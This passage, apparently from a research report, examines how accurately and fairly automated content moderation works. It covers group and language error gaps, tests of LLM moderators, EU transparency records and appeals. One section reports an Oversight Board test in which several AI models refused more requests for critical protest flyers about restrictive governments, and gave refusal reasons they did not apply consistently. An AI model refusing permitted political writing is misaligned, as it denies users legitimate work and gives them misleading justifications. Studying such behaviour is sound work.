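| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,100 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |

If a group writes one of every 50 harmless posts, a tester who samples at random would have to label about 115,000 harmless posts to find 2,300 from that group. Sampling each group separately requires much less labeling.

Comparing many groups can also mislead, because one will come last even if their true error rates are equal. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10 percent. The measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 posts per language, and 4.6 with 400. The researchers recommend shuffling the results between languages many times to see how large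 a gap chance produces, and reporting that figure beside the observed gap.

### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

Moderation software generally can't be equally precise for every group and also remove the same share of each group's harmless posts if one group breaks the rules more often than another.

Suppose groups A and B each publish 10,000 posts. In group A 10 percent break a rule, and in group B 2 percent do. The software treats both alike, catching 80 percent of violations and wrongly removing 1 percent of harmless posts:

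| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break a rule | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct removals | 800 | 160 |
| Harmless posts | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrongful removals | 90 | 98 |
| Precision | 90% | 62% |

To reach 90 percent precision for group B while still catching 160 violations, the software could wrongly remove only 18 of B's harmless posts, or 0.18 percent. A harmless post from group A would then be more than five times as likely to be removed as one from group B.

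The formula for precision shows that this isn't a peculiarity of the example. If *p* is the share of posts that break the rule, *r* the share of those that the system catches, *v* its precision and *f* the share of harmless posts it removes, then

*f* = *r* × [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*]

Suppose a moderation system catches the same share of violations in two groups, and the same share of its removals are correct in each. If the groups break the rules at different rates, the system must wrongly remove different shares of their harmless posts, unless it never removes a harmless post or never catches a violation. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation in 2017 for software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime.

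A platform therefore has to choose between equal precision and equal error rates, depending on what the figure is for. Precision measures how far a reviewer can trust a flag. A user who has done nothing wrong cares about *f*, the chance of losing a harmless post, so equal error rates are the better test of fair treatment. Comparing precision across two languages can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out. An outsider could work out *f* from the accuracy, precision and recall that platforms report in the EU, but only if the platform measured all three on the same representative sample, including posts it had left up.

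### Early findings on dialect and identity

Maarten Sap and colleagues published the best-known early test in 2019. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. The models learned this from their training labels, in which features of the dialect were correlated with the label "toxic". Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect it was probably in.

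In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues released HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases covering 29 kinds of hateful and harmless language. It includes pairs in which the same slur appears once as an attack and once as a word the targeted group has reclaimed. The four systems they tested, two of them commercial, classified only 18 to 40 percent of the reclaimed slurs correctly. The systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained many harmless uses of swear words but few of slurs.

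Models with dialect bias are still available. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English. Average scores don't measure error rates, which also depend on the threshold for removal. If a platform deletes only posts that score above 0.8, a rise from 0.10 to 0.18 changes nothing, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 could lead to many deletions. Ghimire's interactive tool lets users move the threshold and see how an apparently neutral cut-off turns biased scores into unequal treatment.

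### Commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five moderation services that platforms can rent, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They sent more than five million queries in 2024, using four public datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

The services made very different mistakes on the same texts. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate, which avoids slurs and open insults, Jigsaw's Perspective API wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts but missed 75 percent of hateful ones. Google's service wrongly flagged 39 percent and missed 36 percent. It did worst on texts about Jewish people, flagging 385 of 400. Only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. A platform that used the service to delete posts automatically would have made it nearly impossible to discuss Judaism.

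Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black". As a result, the software flags harmless posts that name a group and misses hateful ones that only hint at it. Part of the difference in error rates between groups may come from the datasets, since texts about one group may be harder to judge than those about another.

### Language models and the same sentence about different groups

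Matched posts remove that uncertainty. For *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) took 421 HateCheck sentences, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, and filled each in turn with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They gave the results to four language models from Chinese companies and calculated, for each group,

excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups on the same sentences.

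All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 95 percent. But one model, Hy4, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and a DeepSeek model missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. In 22 of the 30 sentences about women that it missed, its rationale played down the attack in this way, while its rationale for another group cited that group's protected status. The rationales may not describe how the model reached its verdicts, but a supervisor who compares them can see that the platform would give users inconsistent reasons.

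Most of the gaps in wrongful flags disappeared when groups were compared on matched sentences. In the full test set, one model wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. On the matched sentences, its excess error for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. Eight of its 13 wrong flags on texts about Black people in the full set involved reclaimed slurs, which the set includes only for some groups. These errors still matter because people use those words, but the problem lies with slurs, not with every mention of Black people.

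*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined reclaimed slurs using 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the community. The researchers compared these judgments with those of four general language models, four models built for moderation, and Perspective API, which is being phased out.

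The study measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and almost all scored below zero for the slur reclaimed in Black communities. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use. It was designed to check conversations with chatbots, so the test may be unfair to it, but a platform that used it for posts would get the same result. The sample had only 100 posts per slur, and the general models, such as GPT-4o, are no longer the strongest available.

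### Languages

Flawed labels are a particular problem in languages with little training data. The Center for Democracy and Technology has studied moderation in four such languages: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It found flawed labels in datasets for both Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. According to EFF, this happens because companies hire few annotators who speak these languages and because the languages keep changing. A model trained on such labels will probably make more mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels will underestimate its error rate.

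Native speakers wrote or checked the cases for the multilingual version of HateCheck, which avoids much of this problem. Sabadin and colleagues used it and the English original to test five open systems in eleven languages. They counted how often each system flagged harmless posts that resemble hate speech, such as posts quoting an insult in order to condemn it, and how often it missed implicit hate. These are the results for the two largest models, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B, in four of the languages:

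| Language | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 1% | 26% | 9% |
| German | 65% | 6% | 31% | 16% |
| Arabic | 69% | 16% | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 57% | 40% | 20% | 77% |

The rates are high because the test consists of difficult cases and both models were built to check requests to chatbots. They don't mean that PolyGuard would flag 61 percent of ordinary English posts. The differences between languages are more informative. Both models wrongly flag Hindi text least often but also leave Hindi speakers least protected, so looking only at wrongful flags would give a misleading picture of how the models treat them.

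The gaps between languages in missed hate were far larger than chance would produce. For Qwen3Guard, the best and worst languages differed by 68.6 points, compared with the 23.5 expected if it missed hate equally often in every language. The gaps in wrongful flags were no larger than chance would produce for either model. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged the most harmless posts and, leaving Hindi aside, also missed the most hate. Sabadin and colleagues present Arabic as a case of both failures, but by their own calculation only the gap in missed hate exceeds chance.

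Larger versions of Qwen3Guard were more accurate on average, but the gap between languages widened because they helped most in languages where the small version was already better. The researchers measured how often a system scores a hateful post above a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. The average across nine languages rose from 0.65 for the small version to 0.81 for each of the two larger ones. In Arabic the figure rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour. They tested none of its products, but their argument that moderation should focus on behaviour and not vocabulary suits its business.

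### When equally accurate models disagree

Two models can have the same accuracy, and even the same error rate for every group, and still remove different people's posts. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the best public model.

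On one large dataset, these 35 versions gave conflicting verdicts on 34 percent of the texts. The figure was 38 percent for texts about race and 20 percent for misogynistic or misandrist texts, so chance played a bigger part in decisions about some groups than about others. The versions also disagreed about some texts on which all the human labellers had agreed.

The 34 percent includes every text on which at least one of the 35 versions gave a different verdict from the rest, so the chance that retraining the model once would change a particular verdict is lower. The datasets were also deliberately difficult. Still, the finding makes removals harder to explain. If a post would have stayed up had the model been trained with a different random seed, neither the post's features nor the rule fully explains why it was removed.

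Systems from different companies also score the same text differently. For *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes built 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases, and ran them through seven systems. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's moderation service gave an average score of 0.94, while OpenAI's gave 0.42. For hateful sentences about Christians, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where the researchers work, Mistral's service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

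These comparisons exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because companies don't use the same scale. A score of 0.6 may lead to removal under one system but not another. Still, a platform that changes supplier or retrains its model can't assume that an earlier discrimination test still applies.

### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

Language models may also treat criticism of some governments differently from criticism of others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism.

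In March 2026 the Board sent English prompts to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. Two prompts asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, three asked for an opinion, and two asked for material that justified or joked about violence. The Board repeated every prompt five times from an internet address in Australia and collected 13,524 responses. Software sorted them into refusals and answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97 percent of the time on a test sample.

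The models refused 14 percent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates for the other prompts hardly differed: 41 percent in both cases for opinions, and 94 and 92 percent for violence. The average for flyers and limericks also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
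|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The models sometimes cited rules for refusing that they didn't apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 said it wouldn't make a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but made one against Donald Trump all five times. The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause, which might be the training data, later safety training or deliberate restrictions. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places even though it strongly protects speech, so local law can't be the whole explanation.

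The Board tested whether models would refuse to write political flyers, not whether they would remove them. A model that refuses to write a flyer against the King of Thailand might still leave one up if a person had written it and the platform's rules allowed it. A model used for moderation also has a written rule to apply, which the Board's prompts didn't include. To test removals, the Board could have people write matched flyers about all ten governments, give the models the flyers and a platform's actual rules, and compare how often each model would take them down. The Board's results are a good reason to run that test before using these models to moderate political speech.

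### What supervisors can do about a gap

The best remedy depends on whether the software can distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones in the affected group at all. If it can, a different threshold may be enough. On the implicit-hate dataset, Perspective API missed three-quarters of the hateful texts at the threshold that Hartmann and colleagues used. But it scored a hateful text above a harmless one 83 percent of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts while wrongly flagging some additional harmless ones.

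If a classifier can barely distinguish hateful posts from harmless ones, moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for another. One classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave harmless posts a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the same threshold for both languages, it wrongly flagged 42 percent of harmless French posts and 58 percent of harmless Portuguese ones, but missed 54 percent of the French hate and 25 percent of the Portuguese. Raising the Portuguese threshold would flag fewer harmless posts but miss more hate, because the classifier was little better than guessing in both languages.

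Better labels address the cause of unequal error rates, and Sap's experiment suggests that telling labellers about a writer's dialect can reduce bias before training begins. Models made for particular places also offer some support. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a small classifier for Singapore that generally matched or beat larger commercial systems, and attributes this partly to careful selection of data in the local languages. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a Polish model, reports that multilingual competitors wrongly flagged 16 to 17 percent of Polish prompts and that its own model flagged far fewer. Both teams were testing their own products. Adding a language to the training data is not enough, since PolyGuard's training data includes both Arabic and Hindi.

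Rewriting the rule is the easiest remedy for LLM moderation, with mixed results. Wang and Song tested this by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Excess error for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A supervisor who rewrites a rule to help one group should therefore retest it for all the others.

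When Chance and Chang added explanations of reclaimed language to their prompts, four systems moved closer to the community's judgment and two moved further away. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, but its scores fell for hateful uses as well as reclaimed ones, so it had mostly become more lenient. Two of the moderation models, WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3, don't take the rule from the prompt in a way that allows this, so their users would have to retrain or replace them.

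Stronger evidence supports review by native speakers. The people who checked the multilingual test cases reached a balanced accuracy of 86 percent in Arabic and 92 percent in Hindi, while the best models did little better than chance in those languages. However, they were labelling short test sentences without a moderator's daily quota. Native speakers also disagree among themselves. In French, they labelled 55 percent of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful.

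A platform also has to send the right posts to these reviewers. Many platforms send the posts on which the software is least confident. But 84 percent of the mistakes by MiniMax, another model Wang and Song tested, came with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. If a gap in error rates affects a particular language, sending a share of all flagged posts in that language to people who speak it would catch errors made with high confidence. Reviewers would also need some unflagged posts to find missed violations.

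The last resort is to withdraw the tool for the affected group, which is easy to justify when the tool achieves nothing. Sabadin and colleagues tested a keyword list that missed all the implicit hate in Arabic and still flagged 4 percent of the harmless posts. It might have caught open slurs, which that part of the test left out. Withdrawing a tool that catches many real threats would mean fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations, unless reviewers or a better model took over. None of these studies followed a platform before and after it withdrew a tool, so it is unknown how many more violations would be missed.

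Equally accurate models make different mistakes, so a platform can also train several versions and keep the one with the smallest gap in error rates. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier research that uses this method to find fairer models without losing accuracy. The platform should then measure the gap again on new posts, because the smallest gap among many versions may be partly due to chance.

### Testing without knowing who users are

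Platforms usually know which language a post is in, but often don't know the writer's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Many users would not want to give a social network this information, and a platform that doesn't collect it can leave error rates by demographic group out of its EU reports.

Testers can guess a writer's group from the dialect of the post, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. Suppose the software wrongly removes 2 percent of group A's harmless posts and 4 percent of group B's, the groups are the same size, and the tester assigns 20 percent of each group to the other. The measured rates will be 2.4 and 3.6 percent, a gap of 1.2 percentage points instead of 2. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 3,200 harmless posts per group instead of 1,100. The errors may also be systematic. A tool that recognises only the most distinctive dialect posts would miss members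 of the group who write mostly in standard English, and the software may treat those members differently.

Researchers can ask volunteers to state their group instead of guessing it. Sap's team, for example, used tweets by people who had identified themselves as African American. But volunteers may not be typical of their group. An independent research body could hold their answers and link them to moderation decisions, so that the platform would see only the totals.

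The lack of identity data also affects individual decisions. The community members in Chance and Chang's data could assume that a post came from someone in their group, but a moderator who doesn't know the account can't. The same words may be friendly from one person and hateful from another, so even a perfectly fair reader would sometimes misjudge them without knowing who wrote them.

A test that uses matched posts requires no information about users, so a platform could run one before every new model goes live. The platform would still need real posts, and some way of knowing who wrote them, to learn how many people a gap in error rates affects.

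## What platforms' published records show

Most platforms don't give outside researchers the posts they would need to measure error rates, but EU law requires them to publish transparency reports, risk assessments, audits and a database entry for almost every restriction. Researchers comparing these records have found many contradictions. They have rarely been able to tell whether a particular decision was right, except on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels.

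### What a database entry contains

An entry in the European Commission's database of statements of reasons has 35 fields, some with fixed options and some for free text. If a user in Portugal had posted the breast cancer image and Instagram's software had removed it, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Type and language of content | Image, Portuguese |
| Dates | The day the user posted it and the day the platform acted |
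| Restriction | Removal, with the countries covered and any end date |
| Source | The platform's own initiative |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms, naming the clause |
| Why the content broke the clause | "Image shows uncovered nipples" |
| Facts relied on | "Nudity found in an uploaded image" |
| Category, from a list of 17 | "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" |
| Narrower category (optional) | "Nudity" |
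| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully automated |

Detection and decision have separate fields because software can find a post and a person can then decide what to do about it. The decision field also has a middle option, "partially automated", which could describe a reviewer who studied the post for two minutes or one who just clicked to confirm the software's decision. Trujillo and colleagues (2026) want the Commission to define these options more clearly.

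The database leaves out the post itself to protect privacy, so someone reading the entry above would not see the words "Breast Cancer" and could not tell that the medical exception applied. The entries don't identify users either, so researchers can't use them to calculate an error-rate gap between groups. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) points out that the database also has no field for how to appeal, although the platform must tell the affected user this. Platforms can record that they suspended or closed an account, but no field shows whether an action targets an account or a post, so for accounts they enter "other" as the content type and explain in free text.

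Even so, the database gives outsiders far more information than they had before. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) called it revolutionary compared with reports and audits, because platforms have to keep adding individual decisions that anyone can analyse.

### Two records of the same decisions

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) published the first large audit in *The DSA Transparency Database*. They analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, summarise what this and other early audits found about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in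 their reports but marked no database entry as fully automated. X mentioned some automation in its reports but recorded none in its database entries.

Two years later, these contradictions remained. Trujillo and colleagues compared the entries for the second half of 2025 with the first reports in the EU's standard format. The two sources should give roughly the same number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms:

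| Platform | Database entries | Actions in the transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

X filed about 220,000 entries, all for illegal content and nearly all concerning synthetic media such as deepfakes. According to these entries, X acted on the day the content appeared and used almost no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. In 99 percent of Pinterest's entries, people found the post and software helped with the decision, but according to the company's own report, software alone handled a very high share.

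LinkedIn and Pinterest wrote that when content breaks both the law and their rules, they record only the breach of the rules. X wrote that when it acts on its own initiative, it never does so on the grounds that content is illegal. These explanations help explain why entries seldom mention the law, but not why YouTube's report lists nearly 180 times as many actions as its entries. Part of that gap could be legitimate, since platforms don't have to file statements about deceptive bulk advertising. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that companies may also use separate reporting systems or interpret the same term differently. They suspect that different teams prepared X's report and its entries, because the report was much more complete.

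Even a single report can be inconsistent. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, added up the removals in Instagram's first four reports under the DSA. In the first report, the rows for individual rules added up to 4.9 million removals, but the stated total was 76.3 million. The second report included a separate row for spam, with 29.6 million removals, and the gap between the rows and the stated total fell to 1.4 million. Most of the removals missing from the first report's rows were therefore probably spam.

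The Instagram reports show how much automation varies between rules. In the fourth report, software accounted for 89 percent of removals for hate speech, 28 percent for fraud and 17 percent for restricted goods and services. The single figure for the whole platform, 86 percent, does not show this variation.

### Why the stated reasons are so vague

Kaushal and colleagues estimated that more than 99.8 percent of entries in the database cite a breach of the platform's terms rather than of a law. Those entries are informative only if they make clear which term the user broke. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (October 2026), Ranucci, Leijten and Graus tested how well the database's 17 categories fit platforms' rules. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to sort 447 policy documents from 31 services into the categories. The most common category was the catch-all "other violation", which made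 up 21 percent of the 6,225 assignments.

The model was not very reliable. One of the researchers labelled 75 passages without seeing its answers, and only 30 percent of the model's assignments matched the researcher's labels. The list of categories is better evidence. The catch-all category has its own subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with categories such as the protection of minors. Anyone who breaks a specific rule also breaks the platform's terms, so a platform can truthfully choose the catch-all every time. Ranucci and colleagues recommend more compulsory fields and different lists for different kinds of service, since Wikipedia, online shops and pornography sites now share one list.

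Platforms often don't use the free-text fields to clarify a vague category. In November 2026, Brandes published an assessment of 25 real statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and Twitch. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. In 18 statements (24 on a stricter reading), no free text explained why the item broke the rule. The best statement explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use. Another had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts, which would pass a software check that only looks for blank fields.

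A sample of 25 statements, 23 of them from a single day, can't show how common such entries are. Brandes also didn't see the notices the platforms sent to users, which may have contained more detail. But regulators and researchers who rely on the database see only the entry.

### Moderation during an election

In risk assessments published between August 2024 and January 2025, platforms described what they had done to protect the European Parliament election of June 2024. TikTok, for instance, had introduced new automated measures. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had taken the most measures, while Pinterest and LinkedIn said that users didn't come to their platforms for politics.

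In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these measures in 1.58 billion database entries from March to October 2024. Neither the number of actions nor their speed changed meaningfully around the election. The one clear exception was on LinkedIn, which acted on 11 September against a large batch of comments from mid-July for election misinformation. People made almost all of these decisions. The researchers could identify the episode because LinkedIn had used the specific category for harm to elections. When Facebook's numbers jumped on 29 September, its entries cited only a broad section of Meta's terms on what users may share and do.

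The lack of a visible change doesn't prove that the platforms did nothing. They may have thought their usual moderation was sufficient, or taken preventive measures that produce no statements of reasons. Vague entries could also have hidden a real change. On average, platforms used the vaguest category, "scope of platform service", for 43 percent of entries in the database's first 100 days and 41 percent in the last 100 days of the study. Some records were plainly wrong. On one day in May, TikTok filed about 12,000 entries that showed it acting on content before anyone had posted it.

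Risk assessments can't settle the matter either, because each company chooses its own method. Independent auditors from firms such as EY and KPMG are better placed because the DSA gives them access to a platform's internal data. However, Sekwenz and colleagues cite research by Terzis that found a need for more robust audit methods and more independent oversight.

Tessa, Amram and colleagues propose a more direct check. Regulators or approved researchers would use Article 40 of the DSA to obtain the original posts, work out what each entry should have contained, and compare that with what the platform filed. They suggest using AI to classify the posts because there are so many. Having people independently label a smaller random sample would be safer, because an AI model might make the same errors as the platform's software.

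### Why accuracy figures aren't comparable

Platforms used to design their own transparency reports. In 2024, the Commission adopted templates that replaced these reports with machine-readable tables, using the same categories for every platform. The tables cover users' reports, the platform's own actions, complaints, automated systems and the languages moderators speak.

Platforms were instructed to break down their software's accuracy by language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube did so by country, and Pinterest did neither. A figure for Finland mixes posts in Finnish and Swedish, so it could hide a high error rate in Swedish. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content.

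A more basic problem is that platforms seem to have measured accuracy on very different sets of posts. Their own figures suggest this. If accuracy *A*, precision *v* and recall *r* all describe the same set, the share of posts in it that broke a rule is

*p* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *v*)/*v*]

The top of the fraction is the share of posts that the software judged wrongly. The bottom is the number of mistakes for each real violation, counting both missed violations and wrongful removals. Applying this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected gives:

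| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

Facebook's higher accuracy does not show that its software is better than TikTok's, because the two companies' figures appear to come from different kinds of samples. Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary posts, in which violations are rare, so software that never removed anything would be right about 99 percent of the time. TikTok's figures fit a sample in which nearly every post broke a rule, so software that removed everything would be right about 96 percent of the time, more often than TikTok's own software.

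Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same set of posts, because that precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least 89 percent. Snapchat may have averaged figures from different countries or systems. If other platforms did the same, the shares implied by their figures are only rough estimates.

The same company can also publish different figures for what sounds like the same measure. Instagram's precision was 97 percent in its EU report for the second half of 2025, but Meta's global figure for the third quarter was just over 87 percent. Both may be correct, because the EU figure covers automated systems while the global one covers most kinds of enforcement.

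### Measuring errors through appeals

"Error rate" is just as ambiguous. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that EU rules let a platform base its accuracy figure on a fresh review of a sample or simply on the outcomes of complaints. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal against 400 removals, and the platform reverses 150:

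| How the platform measures errors | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review a random sample of removals | About 1,000 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 150 in 10,000 | 1.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 150 in 400 | 37.5% |

The platform can report an accuracy of 98.5 percent because it counts only the mistakes it admits on appeal. If it granted 75 appeals instead of 150, its reported error rate would halve to 0.75 percent, even though its software had made just as many mistakes.

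Reversals are still useful as a minimum. If the platform has admitted 150 mistakes, it made at least 150, however unrepresentative the people who appealed were. Suppose it had promised in advance that at most a share *b* of its removals would be wrong. With *D* removals, *R* reversals and a share *ε* of reversals that weren't real admissions of error, such as goodwill gestures, it has broken the promise if

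(1 − *ε*) × *R*/*D* > *b*

In the example, 150 reversals would prove that the platform had broken its promise of a 1 percent error rate, unless more than a third of them weren't real admissions of a mistake. User reports can set a similar limit on recall. If software correctly removed 9,000 posts and reports led the platform to remove another 1,000 that the software had missed, the software caught at most 90 percent of violations.

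This method can show that a system is inaccurate but not that it is accurate, because a low number of reversals may only mean that few people appealed. Agarwal and colleagues add that it can't detect discrimination. In their paper, which is purely theoretical, they point out that outsiders can't use the method because the DSA requires platforms to report their past accuracy but not to commit to a target. They would require platforms to publish a target in advance, though they acknowledge that companies might set targets low enough to be sure of meeting them.

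### Bluesky's public labels

Bluesky's moderation service attaches labels such as "porn", "rude" or "threat" to posts. Anyone can download the individual labels and look up most of the posts, rather than relying on summaries. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides a post, shows a warning or does nothing. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10.6 million labels that the service gave to posts in 2025.

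Bluesky's records contain exact times, which the researchers used to infer where software acted alone. Half of the "porn" labels appeared within seconds of the post, but the median for "rude" was 8.4 days. Bluesky's transparency report confirmed that people apply the "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels. One label for sexual art usually took days to appear, although the report listed no human involvement. An earlier report explained the delay, stating that Bluesky mostly applied this label after users had appealed against a wrong automated one. The EU database gives only dates, so researchers can't use it to tell a decision that took two seconds from one that took two hours.

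Singh and colleagues measured precision by judging 1,000 labelled posts themselves, and agreed that 83.7 percent were harmful. They agreed with every "porn" label but with only 51 percent of the "rude" ones. Most of the "rude" posts were replies, which the researchers read without the surrounding conversation, so some of the disagreement may be their own error. They also sampled each kind of label about equally, although "porn" is by far the most common. Weighting their results by how often Bluesky uses each label raises the precision to about 95 percent. Both figures are legitimate, but readers could not interpret either one if a platform published it without its method.

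To estimate recall, the share of harmful posts that Bluesky labels, the researchers read 1,000 random posts. They found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, or 22 percent. With so few harmful posts, the true figure could plausibly be from about 11 to 41 percent. All six had labels that software usually applies. Human moderators had caught none of the other 21, probably because they mainly see posts that someone has reported.

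Singh and colleagues could investigate why Bluesky's software missed posts because Bluesky had published the rules that turn image scores into labels, and the researchers had access to a version of the commercial classifier it uses. Their reconstruction of the system flagged 311 of 336 images that Bluesky had labelled. They then examined 336 similar but unlabelled images and found 36 harmful ones that both Bluesky and the reconstruction had missed. In 22 cases, the relevant score was below the cut-off. In the other 14, the classifier had detected something suggestive, but Bluesky's rules did not use that type of score. Bluesky could correct the first problem by lowering a cut-off, at the risk of more wrong labels, and the second by adding a rule.

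Other platforms couldn't simply copy this design, because Bluesky's posts are already public, whereas a public record of moderation in private groups would expose what people wrote there. The researchers could retrieve only about two-thirds of the labelled posts, partly because some had since been deleted. Their precision test left out the 214,000 takedown labels in their data, so it doesn't measure how often Bluesky was right to remove a post.

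## What the outcomes of appeals show

An appeal is one of the few times someone re-examines a moderation decision. Platforms and dispute settlement bodies now record large numbers of appeal outcomes. But users who appeal aren't a random sample, so reversals are a poor guide to how often platforms get decisions wrong.

### Appeals inside platforms

In the first two years of the DSA, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms, which reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). The figures cover restrictions on both posts and accounts.

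The Commission's announcement doesn't break the total down by platform or by type of decision, so readers can't tell whether people won more often over deleted comments than over closed accounts. It also doesn't distinguish appeals that a person decided from those that software largely decided, so the 30 percent doesn't measure how well human review works.

The share of decisions that users appeal is harder to establish. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million database entries in half a year, and at that rate two years would produce about 2.5 billion. Tessa and colleagues studied 1.58 billion entries from eight months of 2024, a rate that would produce about 4.7 billion in two years. Dividing the Commission's figure of 165 million appeals by these totals gives an appeal rate of roughly 3.5 to 6.5 percent. The true rate on social media is probably lower, because the Commission's figure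 isn't limited to social media and several companies make far more decisions than the number of entries they file.

### From reversals to error rates

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal against 300 of the removals, and the platform reverses 90, a reversal rate of 30 percent. The platform's overall error rate also depends on how many of the 9,700 unappealed removals were wrong, which the appeal figures do not show. If none were wrong, the error rate is 0.9 percent (90 of 10,000). If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it is 30 percent.

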